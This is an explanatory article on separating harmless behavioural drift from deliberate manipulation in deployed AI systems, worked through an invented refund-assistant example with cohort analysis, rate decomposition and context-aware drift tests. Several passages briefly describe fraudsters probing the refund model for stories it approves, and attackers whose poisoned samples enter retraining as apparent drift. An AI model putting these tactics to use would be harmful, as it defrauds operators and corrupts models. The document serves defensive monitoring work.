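# Telling behavioural drift from deliberate manipulation in deployed AI models with changing traffic

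## Why outputs change, and why the cause matters

A deployed AI model is one that people or other software already rely on, such as an email filter, a loan-scoring program or a customer service chatbot. Its outputs usually change over time. For example, a bank's model might reject more applicants in March than in February, or a fraud detector might flag twice as many payments on a Friday. Often this happens because different people are using the system or an engineer has altered it. Occasionally, someone deliberately manipulates the outputs to take money or do damage.

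Behavioural drift is a change in a deployed system's outputs that nobody caused in order to exploit or damage it. Manipulation is a deliberate attempt to change a system's outputs without the permission of its operator, the organisation that runs it. Manipulation can work through the system's inputs, the data it learns from, the content it retrieves (documents it looks up as it answers) or its configuration. Drift and manipulation can look the same on an operator's charts. Ordinary traffic makes them harder to tell apart because it also varies with the season, promotions and the channels through which customers arrive.

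The retailer in this example and all its figures are invented. It runs a refund assistant, a language model that approves or refuses customers' refund requests. The assistant handles 100,000 requests a week from the retailer's app, its website and the partner shops that sell its goods. The retailer uses one quiet week as its reference.

| Channel (invented case, reference week) | Share of requests | Requests | Approval rate | Approvals |
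|---|---|---|---|---|
| App | 60% | 60,000 | 10% | 6,000 |
| Web | 30% | 30,000 | 20% | 6,000 |
| Partner shops | 10% | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 |
| All | 100% | 100,000 | 16% | 16,000 |

### What the operator can see

The retailer's logs record each request, the channel it came through and the decision. If the engineers were careful, the logs also record the version of the model and of its prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request). They do not record whether the decision was right, which is what the retailer most wants to know.

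Machine-learning engineers call the right answer for a case its label, and labels tend to come late. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation, a customer's report or a chargeback, and a loan goes bad months after the lender approved it (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*). For the refund assistant, the label might arrive when a warehouse worker opens the returned parcel, but some parcels never come back.

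The system's own decisions can also make labels unreliable or unavailable. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes this problem in medicine, where a model's recommendation may alter the outcome later used to check it. Refunds have a similar problem, because a customer whose claim the assistant refuses has little reason to send the goods in, so nobody learns whether the claim was valid.

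So operators watch substitutes for direct measures of quality, mainly the mix of inputs and how often the model gives each output. These are easy to collect and available immediately, but Leest and colleagues note that such measures correlate only weakly with actual losses in performance.

### Five families of cause

In *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, the same research group (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) writes that the usual warning signal shows that something changed but not why. The possible causes they list include bad data, deployment bugs, changing user behaviour and the system's own actions, but not attacks. If we add attacks and separate authorised changes from bugs, the causes fall into five families.

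A cohort is a group of requests that share a recorded property, such as channel, region or age of account, and the traffic mix is the share of all requests that comes from each cohort. When the mix changes, the total across all requests can change even if the model treats every cohort as before. In the 2025 paper's example, a company's customer activity figures change because more young people have joined, while the link between age and activity stays the same. A company can also change the mix itself. If it changes its rule for which customers to contact, the model that then picks their promotional offers receives a different set of customers.

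In other cases the world changes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical model trained in August to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays. In the training data 0.1% of patients have the disease, and for several months the model flags roughly 0.1%. In January it flags 5%, although nobody has changed the model. More patients may simply be ill.

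Data and software faults can look much the same from outside. Suppose a music service predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much they listen. To count each user's activity, its software joins two tables by matching their records. If mismatched identifiers break the join, the software finds no events for some users and fills in zero. Those users then appear to have stopped listening, even though they are listening as much as ever. Software faults can also affect language models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, on a change made to its coding tool Claude Code on 26 March 2026. The change was meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle, but a bug cleared it at every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

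An authorised change, unlike a fault, is deliberate. Earlier that month, on 4 March, Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the high setting made some users wait too long. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, but users complained and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. A silent system change is a change to the model, its prompt, its settings or the software around it that is not announced to the people who depend on the system.

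The last family of causes is manipulation. Spam filtering is an old example. A sender rewords a message until it gets past the filter, then sends more of the version that worked. The refund assistant is vulnerable to the same tactic, since a group of fraudsters could try different stories, find one that the assistant tends to approve and share it. Attackers can also target the data a model learns from.

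The first four families all count as behavioural drift, whatever harm they do. Nothing stops several of them from acting in the same week.

### Three patterns in the data

Statisticians also classify changes by which part of the data has changed. If *x* is an input (a refund request with its details) and *y* is the right answer (refund or no refund), then P(x) is how often each kind of request occurs, P(y) is how often each answer is the right one, and P(y | x) is the chance that an answer is right given the request. A distribution shift is a change in P(x, y), the joint frequency of inputs and right answers, between the data a system's makers built or tested it on and the data it receives now. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) formally defines the three main kinds.

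In a covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. After a glassware sale, the invented retailer gets more requests about breakages, but the correct answer to each request is the same as it would have been before the sale.

In a label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. If a factory ships a bad batch of kettles, for example, more customers will have a valid claim, but valid and invalid claims will each look the same as they did before.

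Concept drift is a change in the right answer for the same input, which means that P(y | x) changes. For example, if the retailer extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, the model should now approve a refund request made on day 45 that it should have refused last month.

Under these definitions, a label shift usually changes P(y | x) as well. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with coughing, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in normal times but much stronger evidence in an epidemic. In a made-up example, suppose 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. If 0.1% of people have pneumonia, someone with a cough has a 0.8% chance of having it. If 5% have it, the chance is about 30%. The disease causes coughing equally often in both cases, so P(x | y) is the same and only the base rate has changed. The term "concept drift" is best kept for changes in P(y | x) that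 a new base rate cannot explain.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish covariate shift from label shift by the direction of causation. They reserve covariate shift for problems where the input determines the answer, and label shift for problems where the answer produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. A refund assistant handles both kinds of problem. The date on a receipt determines whether a claim is in time, while a broken kettle causes the complaint about it.

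Papers use these terms inconsistently. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) defines concept drift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers, which covers all three kinds, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) defines it about as broadly. Even the narrow definitions are incomplete. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the usual definition of prior probability shift doesn't specify whether P(x) also changes, and that such points are often left unaddressed in the literature.

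These distinctions matter to an operator without labels because the three patterns affect output rates differently. If the model is fixed and its output depends only on the input, the rate of each output can change only when the mix of inputs changes. Covariate shift changes that mix directly. Label shift changes it indirectly, because a different balance of right answers brings a different balance of requests. Concept drift alone need not change it. When the retailer extends its returns period and nobody updates the assistant, the approval rate can stay flat while the assistant wrongly refuses every return requested between day 31 and day 60.

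When the chart shows a change, the operator cannot tell from the inputs alone which pattern is behind it. Lipton and colleagues state that detecting, measuring and correcting for the shift is impossible with labels only for the old data and no assumption about how the distribution changed.

### One pattern, several origins

A change in data can be both a shift and an attack, because "shift" describes the pattern and "adversarial" describes its cause. Much confusion comes from treating the two as mutually exclusive. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list adversaries among the causes of shifts, along with seasons and new regions, and hold that an adversary can introduce any kind of shift.

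In the refund case, for example, fraudsters who send a flood of claims through the partner shops change P(x), as a popular promotion in those shops would. If their claims look like the false claims the retailer has always received, only more numerous, the result is a label shift. If they copy the wording of honest customers closely enough, a text that used to come almost always from someone with a broken kettle now often comes from someone without one. This is concept drift by definition, because the right answer for the same input has changed.

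Some attacks can be distinguished from harmless changes. *USAD* (2026) starts with a standard set of small photographs and compares a harmless change, a newer collection of similar pictures, with an attack that makes tiny pixel alterations computed to fool the classifier. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless batches, the method's two statistics caught 99.57% and 99.93% of the altered ones. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues) reports a similar separation, in results it describes as preliminary, for systems that detect network intrusions and Android malware. Its method adds noise to each sample and measures how much the model's output changes, on the theory that noise disrupts an attacker's hidden trigger more than it disturbs a sample that is merely new.

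Both results help operators who face those attacks, but they depend on the attacker having put something artificial into the input. A person who falsely claims, in an ordinary sentence, that a parcel never arrived has added nothing artificial. The sentence is false only because the parcel did arrive.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

The standard remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data. This makes sense for an intrusion detector, since each new application on a network produces traffic that the old model has not seen and may mistake for an attack. But many drift detectors measure how far a sample lies from the old data, and an attacker's samples can lie far from it too. As Yudin and colleagues explain, those samples can then enter the retraining set as if they were genuine drift, and retraining entrenches the attack by teaching the model what the attacker wanted it to learn.

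The opposite mistake harms customers. If the retailer treats a surge of real claims as fraud and blocks the channel they come through, it turns away people with broken goods when more of them than usual need help. It may not discover the mistake for a while, because blocked claims produce no labels.

Mistaking a fault for a change in the population, or the reverse, also does damage, and Leest and colleagues measured some of it on the music-service example. They tried two common ways of estimating a model's current performance without fresh labels. Reweighting gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble today's inputs, which makes sense if the population has changed. Matching links today's records to old labelled ones and copies the labels over, which makes sense if only the recording has changed. The researchers then simulated a real fall in activity, a broken join that set activity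 to zero in half the rows, and both together. The table shows each method's average error in estimating the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

| What really happened | Assume nothing changed | Reweighting | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption about the cause was right, but worse than assuming no change when it was wrong. The test used one model and one dataset with artificial faults, so the exact figures will not carry over to other systems, but the reason for the errors should. The remedy also depends on the cause, since a changed population may require retraining the model, whereas a broken join needs to be fixed.

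A final mistake is to dismiss a real change as noise. When Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, it at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Three separate changes had affected different slices of traffic on different schedules, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The company's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. One of the changes, the lowered reasoning effort, stayed in place for almost five weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a similar case from the previous summer, in which apparently normal variation in Claude's performance turned out to be three distinct bugs.

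### How NIST divides the work

Organisations tend to assign drift and attacks to different people, and the main official survey of the field, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2026, also separates them. The survey, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4), sorts the monitoring of AI systems into six categories. Drift comes under functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as its makers intended. Attacks come under security monitoring, which checks whether the system is safe from attack and misuse. The other four are operational monitoring, human factors, compliance and large-scale impacts. The categories overlap, according to a footnote.

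The categories came from 23 papers and three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for invited outside experts and a larger one for members of a NIST consortium. The reading list later grew to 87 papers. Nobody recorded the sessions, so two reviewers sorted what participants had said using notes and shared documents. The report gives a total of over 250 participants, but its attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216. The report is therefore a careful record of what practitioners find difficult, and does not test any monitoring method. One participant complained that it is unclear what to do after finding an anomaly.

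That complaint identifies the division's weak point, which is that an alarm comes in before anyone knows its cause. The categories work well for organising a department, but if the drift team explains a jump in approvals as seasonal and the security team never sees it, the assignment to a team has determined the diagnosis without any evidence.

### The promotion week

The invented retailer now runs a promotion. That week, the refund assistant approves 23.5% of requests, compared with 16% in the reference week. On 100,000 requests, that is 7,500 extra refunds.

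The promotion may have changed who is making requests, or left more customers with goods they have reason to return. A data feed may have broken in the rush, or an engineer may have adjusted the prompt to cope with the volume without telling anyone. Fraud is also easier to hide during a promotion, because everyone expects the numbers to look odd. Most of the parcels are still in the post, so the retailer has very few labels to go with its requests, decisions and version records. It needs to work out how much of the rise from 16% to 23.5% each of these causes could explain, and whether anyone intended it.

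## Dividing traffic into cohorts and separating mix from behaviour

The invented retailer's analysts can break down the promotion week's 23.5% approval rate by channel and set it beside the reference week.

| Channel (invented case) | Share, reference week | Share, promotion week | Approval rate, reference week | Approval rate, promotion week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App | 60% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
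| Web | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Partner shops | 10% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 16% | 23.5% |

The assistant approved the same share of requests from the app and the website as before. The partner shops sent three times as many requests, and the assistant approved 45% of them instead of 40%. So the retailer has to explain a change in who is asking and a smaller change in the answers one group receives.

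### Choosing the cohorts

A good cohort groups requests that are normally similar and tend to change together. Dividing requests by channel works for the retailer because the partner shops sell different goods on different terms. Most operators could also record several other properties.

| Property | Why approval rates might differ | How easily a claimant can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Different goods, customers and terms of sale | Anyone can pick a channel, but not disguise it if the retailer's own servers record it |
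| Campaign | Discounts attract different buyers | Easily if a code in a link identifies the campaign, less so if the order record does |
| Region | Couriers and consumer law vary | With difficulty for a delivery address, easily for an internet address |
| Account age | New customers know the rules less well | Slowly, though fraudsters can buy old accounts |
| Language | The model may handle some languages worse | At no cost |
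| Task type | A late parcel and a broken kettle need different evidence | At no cost, if the claimant's own words determine the type |
| Human or automated client | Software can send uniform requests in bulk | Easily if the client identifies itself, less so if the retailer issues keys |

The last column matters because attackers go where approval is easiest. Suppose the retailer checked claims in English closely but claims in other languages loosely, because few customers make them. A fraudster could translate a story in seconds to avoid the close check. Cohorts based on the retailer's own records, such as the order or the payment, are therefore stronger than cohorts based on anything the claimant types. A fraudster can still get into some of these cohorts, for example by buying something from a partner shop.

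### How finely to divide

Narrow cohorts are useful because a total can hide even a large change in a small group. In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) give an example in which a model's accuracy drops to zero for 2% of the population while its overall accuracy falls by only about 2%. They tested four common drift detectors, which monitor a model's errors across all the data, on simulated loan applications. They ran 100 experiments for each group size, from 1% of the data to all of it. In half of them the right answers changed for one randomly chosen group, and in the other half nothing changed. The detectors did almost perfectly when the group made up about 10% of the data or more. None did well on smaller groups, where they rarely raised false alarms but missed the real changes.

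Watching the groups separately helps detect changes. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2024) describes DriftInspector, which lists every combination of recorded attributes that covers at least a minimum share of the training data. It then compares the model's accuracy on each combination between a reference window and a recent one. With a 1% minimum, 48,842 census records produced 192,099 overlapping groups. When the researchers flipped the correct labels inside a random group, DriftInspector missed 14.6% of the changes on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.6%. DDM, a standard detector that watches the overall error rate, missed 25.3%. Both studies measured accuracy, which requires labels. The retailer could apply the same design to approval rates, but it shouldn't expect the same results.

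Narrow cohorts contain too little data. Three channels, five regions, four languages, three bands of account age, four task types and two kinds of client make 1,440 combinations. If the retailer's 100,000 weekly requests were spread evenly across them, each would get about 69. Chance alone could then move a 16% approval rate by almost 9 points in either direction, so a real change of 5 points would not stand out. The partner channel as a whole had 10,000 requests in one week and 30,000 in the other, so chance can explain a difference of only about 1 point between the two weeks. Every extra cohort also adds another opportunity for a false alarm.

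A reasonable compromise is to monitor each property on its own, which gives 21 overlapping cohorts in this example, and add combinations only where the operator has reason to expect trouble, such as new accounts in partner shops.

The operator should settle the list before an alarm goes off. An analyst who searches 1,440 combinations afterwards will find some with a striking rise even if nothing has changed. With enough properties to choose from, someone who wants to dismiss an alarm can also usually find a division that makes a real change look like a harmless change in mix. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) require a domain expert to choose in advance the smallest group and the smallest change worth investigating, partly because people who receive alarms about trivial changes stop paying attention to them. The operator should add each new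 campaign to the list when it launches rather than wait until its numbers look odd.

### Splitting a changed average

With the cohorts fixed, the retailer can calculate how much of the 7.5-point rise comes from the traffic mix and how much from changes inside cohorts. Let *s* be a cohort's share of requests and *r* its approval rate, with 0 for the reference week and 1 for the promotion week. The overall rate *R* is the sum of share times rate over all cohorts, so the change is

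R₁ − R₀ = Σ s₁r₁ − Σ s₀r₀.

Now imagine a week with the promotion's mix but the reference week's approval rates. Its overall rate would be Σ s₁r₀, which is 0.4 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.3 × 40%, or 22%. Adding and subtracting this quantity gives

R₁ − R₀ = Σ (s₁ − s₀)r₀ + Σ s₁(r₁ − r₀).

The first sum, the mix part, is 22 − 16 = 6.0 points. The second, the within-cohort part, is 23.5 − 22 = 1.5 points.

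But the imaginary week could equally combine the reference week's mix with the promotion's approval rates. Its overall rate would then be 16.5%, making the within-cohort part 0.5 points and the mix part 7.0 points. An analyst can also average the two versions.

| Weights (invented case) | Mix part | Within-cohort part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix change at reference-week rates | 6.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
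| Average of the two versions | 6.5 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| Mix change at promotion-week rates | 7.0 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

The versions differ in how they assign 1,000 approvals. The partner shops sent 30,000 requests in the promotion week, and the 5-point rise in their approval rate added 1,500 approvals. Of these, 500 came from the 10,000 requests the shops would have sent anyway. The other 1,000 came from the 20,000 additional requests and would not have happened without both the extra requests and the higher rate, so no arithmetic can assign them to one change alone.

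This method is the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa proposed an additive version in 1955 that treats the two populations symmetrically, according to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015). Oaxaca and Blinder separately introduced a regression version in 1973, which is useful when there are too many properties for a table. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) explains that the two versions give nearly the same results if the regression has a separate indicator for every cell of the table. It also reports the disputed quantity as a separate interaction term. In the refund case, this would give 6.0 points for mix, 0.5 for the partner rate and 1.0 for their interaction. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* leaves out interactions because results are easier to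 interpret without them.

The best version depends on the retailer's question. The answer is 1,500 if it wants to know how many of the promotion week's refunds it would have avoided at the old partner rate, and 500 if it wants to know how many extra refunds the higher rate would cause in a normal week. Dates can also help divide the disputed approvals. If the partner shops' share rose on Monday and their approval rate on Thursday, a day-by-day calculation attributes most of those approvals to the rate, because the extra requests were already there when it changed. *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* gives a formula for this kind of continuous change, with examples from birth and death rates.

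In some data the choice of weights reverses the conclusion. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) split the gap in hospital deaths between male and female intensive-care patients into a part due to their condition on admission and a remainder. They did this for 139 subsets of the patients, using first one sex and then the other as the reference. Switching the reference changed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained transformer, although only 19 of the 76 reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. They recommend always reporting both versions and object to averaging them, because the average of a positive and a negative answer hides the disagreement.

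The retailer doesn't have this problem. Since 20 percentage points of traffic moved from the app to the partner shops, the mix part is 20% of the gap between those two channels' approval rates. It would change sign only if the partner rate were below the app rate in one of the weeks, but the partner rate is far higher in both. It is therefore safe to say that the change in mix accounts for between 6 and 7 of the 7.5 points.

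### Simpson's paradox

A total can move in the opposite direction from every cohort in it, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose that in another invented week, with the promotion's traffic mix, an engineer had made the assistant stricter, and it approved 9% of app requests, 18% of web requests and 38% of partner requests. All three rates are lower than in the reference week, but the overall rate rises from 16% to 20.4% because the change in mix adds 6.0 points and the stricter decisions remove only 1.6. A manager who watched only the total might conclude that the assistant had become too generous and make it stricter still.

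Dividing the traffic further can change the picture again, so the finer figures are not always the right ones. Suppose the assistant approves 60% of partner claims about breakages and 30% of other partner claims. If breakages rise from a third of partner claims to half, the partner approval rate rises from 40% to 45%, as it did in the promotion week, even though the assistant treats both types of claim as it did before.

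If the model is fixed and its decisions depend only on the request, a cohort's approval rate, like the total rate, can change only when its requests do. The 5-point rise among partner shops therefore means that either someone or something altered the system, or the partner requests changed in a way that the channel doesn't record.

Either possibility could involve manipulation. Suppose fraudsters have discovered that breakage claims succeed and now describe everything as broken. Breakages again go from a third of partner claims to half, and dividing by claim type attributes the entire rise to the change in mix. An analyst who regards mix changes as harmless would close the case and miss the fraud, because the fraudsters control the claim type that defines the cohorts. It would be better to divide claims by the product listed in the retailer's own order records, since a surge of breakage claims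 for towels would stand out.

The same caution applies to the 6 or 7 points from the channel mix. Economists call the mix part the "explained component", which can mislead here because the result would be the same whether shoppers or fraudsters had sent the 20,000 extra requests from the partner shops.

### Testing for change when the context may vary

Cohort tables work well with a few categories and a single rate. They work less well with a continuous property such as account age, or when the operator wants to know whether anything about the requests has changed. An ordinary drift detector can compare whole distributions, but it tests the assumption (the null hypothesis) that old and new data come from the same distribution. That assumption is plainly false during a promotion, so the detector raises a needless alarm.

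Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, replace this hypothesis with one that allows for known changes. The operator chooses what to monitor, *S*, and a context, *C*, whose distribution may vary freely. For the refund assistant, *S* could be a numerical representation of each request and *C* its channel and the age of the account. The new null hypothesis is that

P(S₀ | C = c) = P(S₁ | C = c)

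for essentially every context *c* that occurs in the new data. In other words, requests from the same channel and from accounts of the same age should look as they did before, however many of each arrive.

The comparison requires overlap, meaning that every context in the new data must also have been possible in the old data. The reverse isn't necessary, so a night's traffic can be compared with a reference set that covers day and night. If the retailer made the campaign code part of the context during a promotion, requests with a new code would have no counterparts in the reference week, and the test could not show whether they were normal.

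The test statistic uses a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of any two records. The ordinary version, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

mean k(old, old) + mean k(new, new) − 2 × mean k(old, new).

If the old and new records come from the same distribution, records are as similar across the two sets as within them, and the MMD is close to zero. The context-aware version sets aside some of the new records (25% in the experiments) and uses only their contexts. For each of these contexts, it calculates an MMD that gives heavy weight to records with similar contexts and very little to the rest. So a partner request from a week-old account is compared mainly with others like it. The statistic is the average of these MMDs, so contexts that are common in the new data influence it most.

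To judge whether the result is too large to be chance, statisticians usually shuffle the "old" and "new" tags at random many times and recalculate. Shuffling fails here because it would also erase the permitted difference in context. Cobb and Van Looveren instead estimate each record's propensity score, the probability that a record with its context is new. If the retailer pooled its two weeks and used channel as the only context, the score would be 40% for an app request, 50% for a web request and 75% for a partner request, since 30,000 of the 40,000 partner requests came in the promotion week. The method gives each record a new tag at random with that probability, which preserves the promotion's mix, and recalculates the statistic. After 100 repetitions, the p-value is the share of recalculated results that exceed the real one.

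One of their experiments closely matches the problem of cohorts whose sizes change. The data came from two overlapping clusters of points. The test was supposed to ignore changes in the clusters' relative sizes and detect a change in the position or spread of either one. The test wasn't given the cluster each point came from, so a separate model estimated the probability that a point belonged to each cluster, and the test used these estimates as the context. The researchers compared their method with a simpler one that selects old records to match the new contexts and then runs an ordinary MMD test.

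The table gives each test's calibration gap and detection. The calibration gap is the distance between the test's p-values and the even spread they should have when only the cluster sizes change. With 100 runs, chance usually produces a gap between 0.046 and 0.146. Detection is the probability that a run with a real change looks more suspicious than a run without one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The real change in these runs moved one cluster by 0.6 standard deviations.

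| Sample size | Calibration gap, context-aware | Calibration gap, matched selection | Detection, context-aware | Detection, matched selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 512 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 1,024 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 2,048 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The simpler method remained poorly calibrated with more data because its selection of old records was never quite right, and larger samples made the test better at detecting that error. The context-aware test had trouble with small changes. For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, it scored 0.53 with 128 records and 0.78 with 2,048.

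A second experiment used photographs in six broad classes, with an image model's predictions as the context. When the researchers changed the contents of one class, the context-aware test scored 0.95 with 1,024 images, while an ordinary MMD test scored 0.65. Both tests scored 1.00 when all six classes changed. The context-aware test is therefore better at finding changes confined to one part of the traffic.

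These were laboratory changes with no adversary. The method also ignores changes in whatever the operator puts into the context. If the retailer copied the photograph experiment and used the assistant's decision as the context, a rise in approvals could not trigger an alarm by itself. If the context were claim type and fraudsters were choosing it, a shift in claim types could not trigger one by itself either.

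### What later work has added

*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) presents context-aware detection as one possible framework, but finds too little research on how operators can specify which changes a detector should ignore. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) later proved a limit on the underlying statistical test. If the context is continuous, such as account age, and the analyst assumes nothing else about the data, any test that keeps its false alarm rate below, say, 5% for every possible case without a change also has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real change. Roughly, this is because no two accounts have exactly the same age, so without further assumptions a difference between old and new requests could always be due to the tiny difference in age.

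In practice, analysts assume that similar contexts produce similar requests, the same assumption that makes a kernel useful. The result doesn't apply to a context with a few categories, such as the retailer's three channels, but it is a reason to be suspicious of any tool that claims to control for many continuous properties without stating its assumptions.

Lee and colleagues also give two general ways to build a test. One adds a column that marks each record as old or new and checks whether that column helps predict the outcome once the context is known. The other reweights one set of records to match the context of the other and then applies an ordinary test. In the refund case, each partner request from the reference week gets a weight of 3, each web request 1 and each app request two thirds. The reweighted approval rate is 22%, as in the decomposition, and the test compares it with 23.5%.

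Errors in the estimated weights can bias such a test. *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) develops a correction for testing whether P(y | x) stayed the same while the inputs changed. The test needs labelled data from both periods, so the retailer could use it only after enough parcels had come back.

### Small cohorts and partial pooling

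Some cohorts are too small for any of these comparisons, and analysts often leave them out or combine them into an "other" category. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) criticises both practices because they hide problems in the small groups, and because "other" may contain groups with little in common.

Partial pooling is a better option. It estimates all the cohorts together and pulls each estimate towards the common average, strongly if the cohort has little data and weakly if it has a lot. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) uses a common form, the hierarchical normal model. It treats each cohort's observed value as its true value plus sampling noise, and the true values as draws from a shared bell curve. The pooled estimate is then

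w × (cohort's own rate) + (1 − w) × (common average), where w = τ² / (τ² + se²).

Here τ is the real spread between cohorts and *se* is the standard error, the typical size of the noise in this cohort's rate.

Suppose the assistant approved 16 of 25 requests (64%) from one small partner shop, while the average for partner shops was 45% and shops' true rates typically differed from that average by 5 points. The standard error for 25 requests is about 10 points, so *w* is 0.2 and the pooled estimate is about 49%. For a shop with 2,500 requests and the same approval rate, the standard error would be 1 point and the pooled estimate about 63%.

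More elaborate versions use regression to borrow information from related groups. *A structured regression approach* reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations, and *Model-based metrics* (2021) fits a model to the whole sample to estimate performance in each group.

Pooling is a weak way to detect manipulation because it treats the small shop as similar to the others, and a shop that fraudsters have just discovered is not. The pooled 49% is a sensible guess for an honest shop that had a lucky week, but pooling would also hide the first 25 requests of an attack. The retailer should rank its shops by pooled rates and keep the raw counts beside them.

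### Cohorts that nobody defined

A fixed list can't include every group that might matter. A fraud ring might favour one model of headphones, bought with gift cards and delivered to parcel lockers, and the retailer would have had no reason to combine those properties in advance.

SHIFT, a method from Singh and colleagues, searches for such groups and keeps its test valid by dividing the data in two. It uses the first part to estimate how much the model's expected error has risen for each kind of input, and groups together those where the rise exceeds a tolerance. It then tests this candidate group on the second part, which played no role in choosing it. The method tests separately for harm from changes in the inputs and harm from changes in the right answers. If it finds either, a second stage looks for a few variables that could explain the harm.

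In one trial, the researchers took a model that predicted readmissions at an academic hospital and applied it at another that served a different population. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's data. The second stage pointed to the number of emergency department visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this figure from their records differently. After they corrected it, the test for harm from changed inputs was no longer significant, so the apparent change in patients was largely a fault in the data.

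SHIFT is less reliable at detecting changes in the right answers than changes in the inputs. In simulations with 8,000 records from each period, it detected a harmful change in the inputs in 94% of trials, but a harmful change in the right answers in only 56%. The two kernel tests used for comparison detected the change in the right answers in 26% and 6% of trials.

SHIFT also needs labels, which the retailer mostly lacks. The retailer could adapt it to search for groups whose approval rate has risen instead of groups with more errors, but this would show only where the outputs had changed, not whether they were wrong. The retailer should split the whole week's data at random into one part for searching and one for testing. If it searched the requests from Monday to Wednesday and tested on the rest, and the fraudsters had switched to a new story by Thursday, a real rise in a group's approval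 rate would look like chance.

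## Building a baseline for seasons and promotions

So far the retailer has compared the partner shops' 45% approval rate in the promotion week with their 40% rate in a quiet week. A baseline is the range of outputs to expect from a cohort at a given time if nothing unusual has happened. Since some change is normal during a promotion, the retailer needs to know how high the partner rate normally goes in a week like this one.

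### Why last week is a poor reference

Drift monitors usually compare a current window of data with an earlier one, such as this week with last week in Leest and colleagues' example. That works when the two weeks are alike. US shoppers spent $13.1 billion online on Black Friday 2026, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). They had spent $3.8 billion the Friday before, a figure that Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* also attributes to Adobe. That is consistent with etailment's *US-Weihnachtsgeschäft* (2026), which reports $82.5 billion for 1 to 22 November, or about $3.75 billion a day. A monitor that compared Black Friday with the previous Friday would have raised an alarm at most American retailers, even without an attack.

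Refund requests also follow a different calendar from sales. Adobe's *Holiday Shopping Season Drove a Record $257.8 Billion Online* (2026) reports that one in seven of the 2025 season's returns came between 26 and 31 December, the last six days of the 61-day season. Mobile devices accounted for 56.4% of spending but only 38.8% of returns. If the retailer predicted refund requests from its sales figures, it would expect the peak too early and too large a share from mobile devices.

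Card payments provide more direct evidence that the calendar shapes this kind of data. Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, studied Belgian face-to-face payments on 92 days from March to May 2015. For every pair of days, they trained a classifier on 20,000 payments from each day and then had it guess which day 10,000 other payments came from. Good guesses meant that the two days differed, and guesses no better than chance meant that they were alike. When the researchers grouped similar days, the four groups matched the calendar almost perfectly:

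- ordinary working days
- Saturdays and most Fridays
- Sundays and public holidays
- weekdays in the Easter school holidays.

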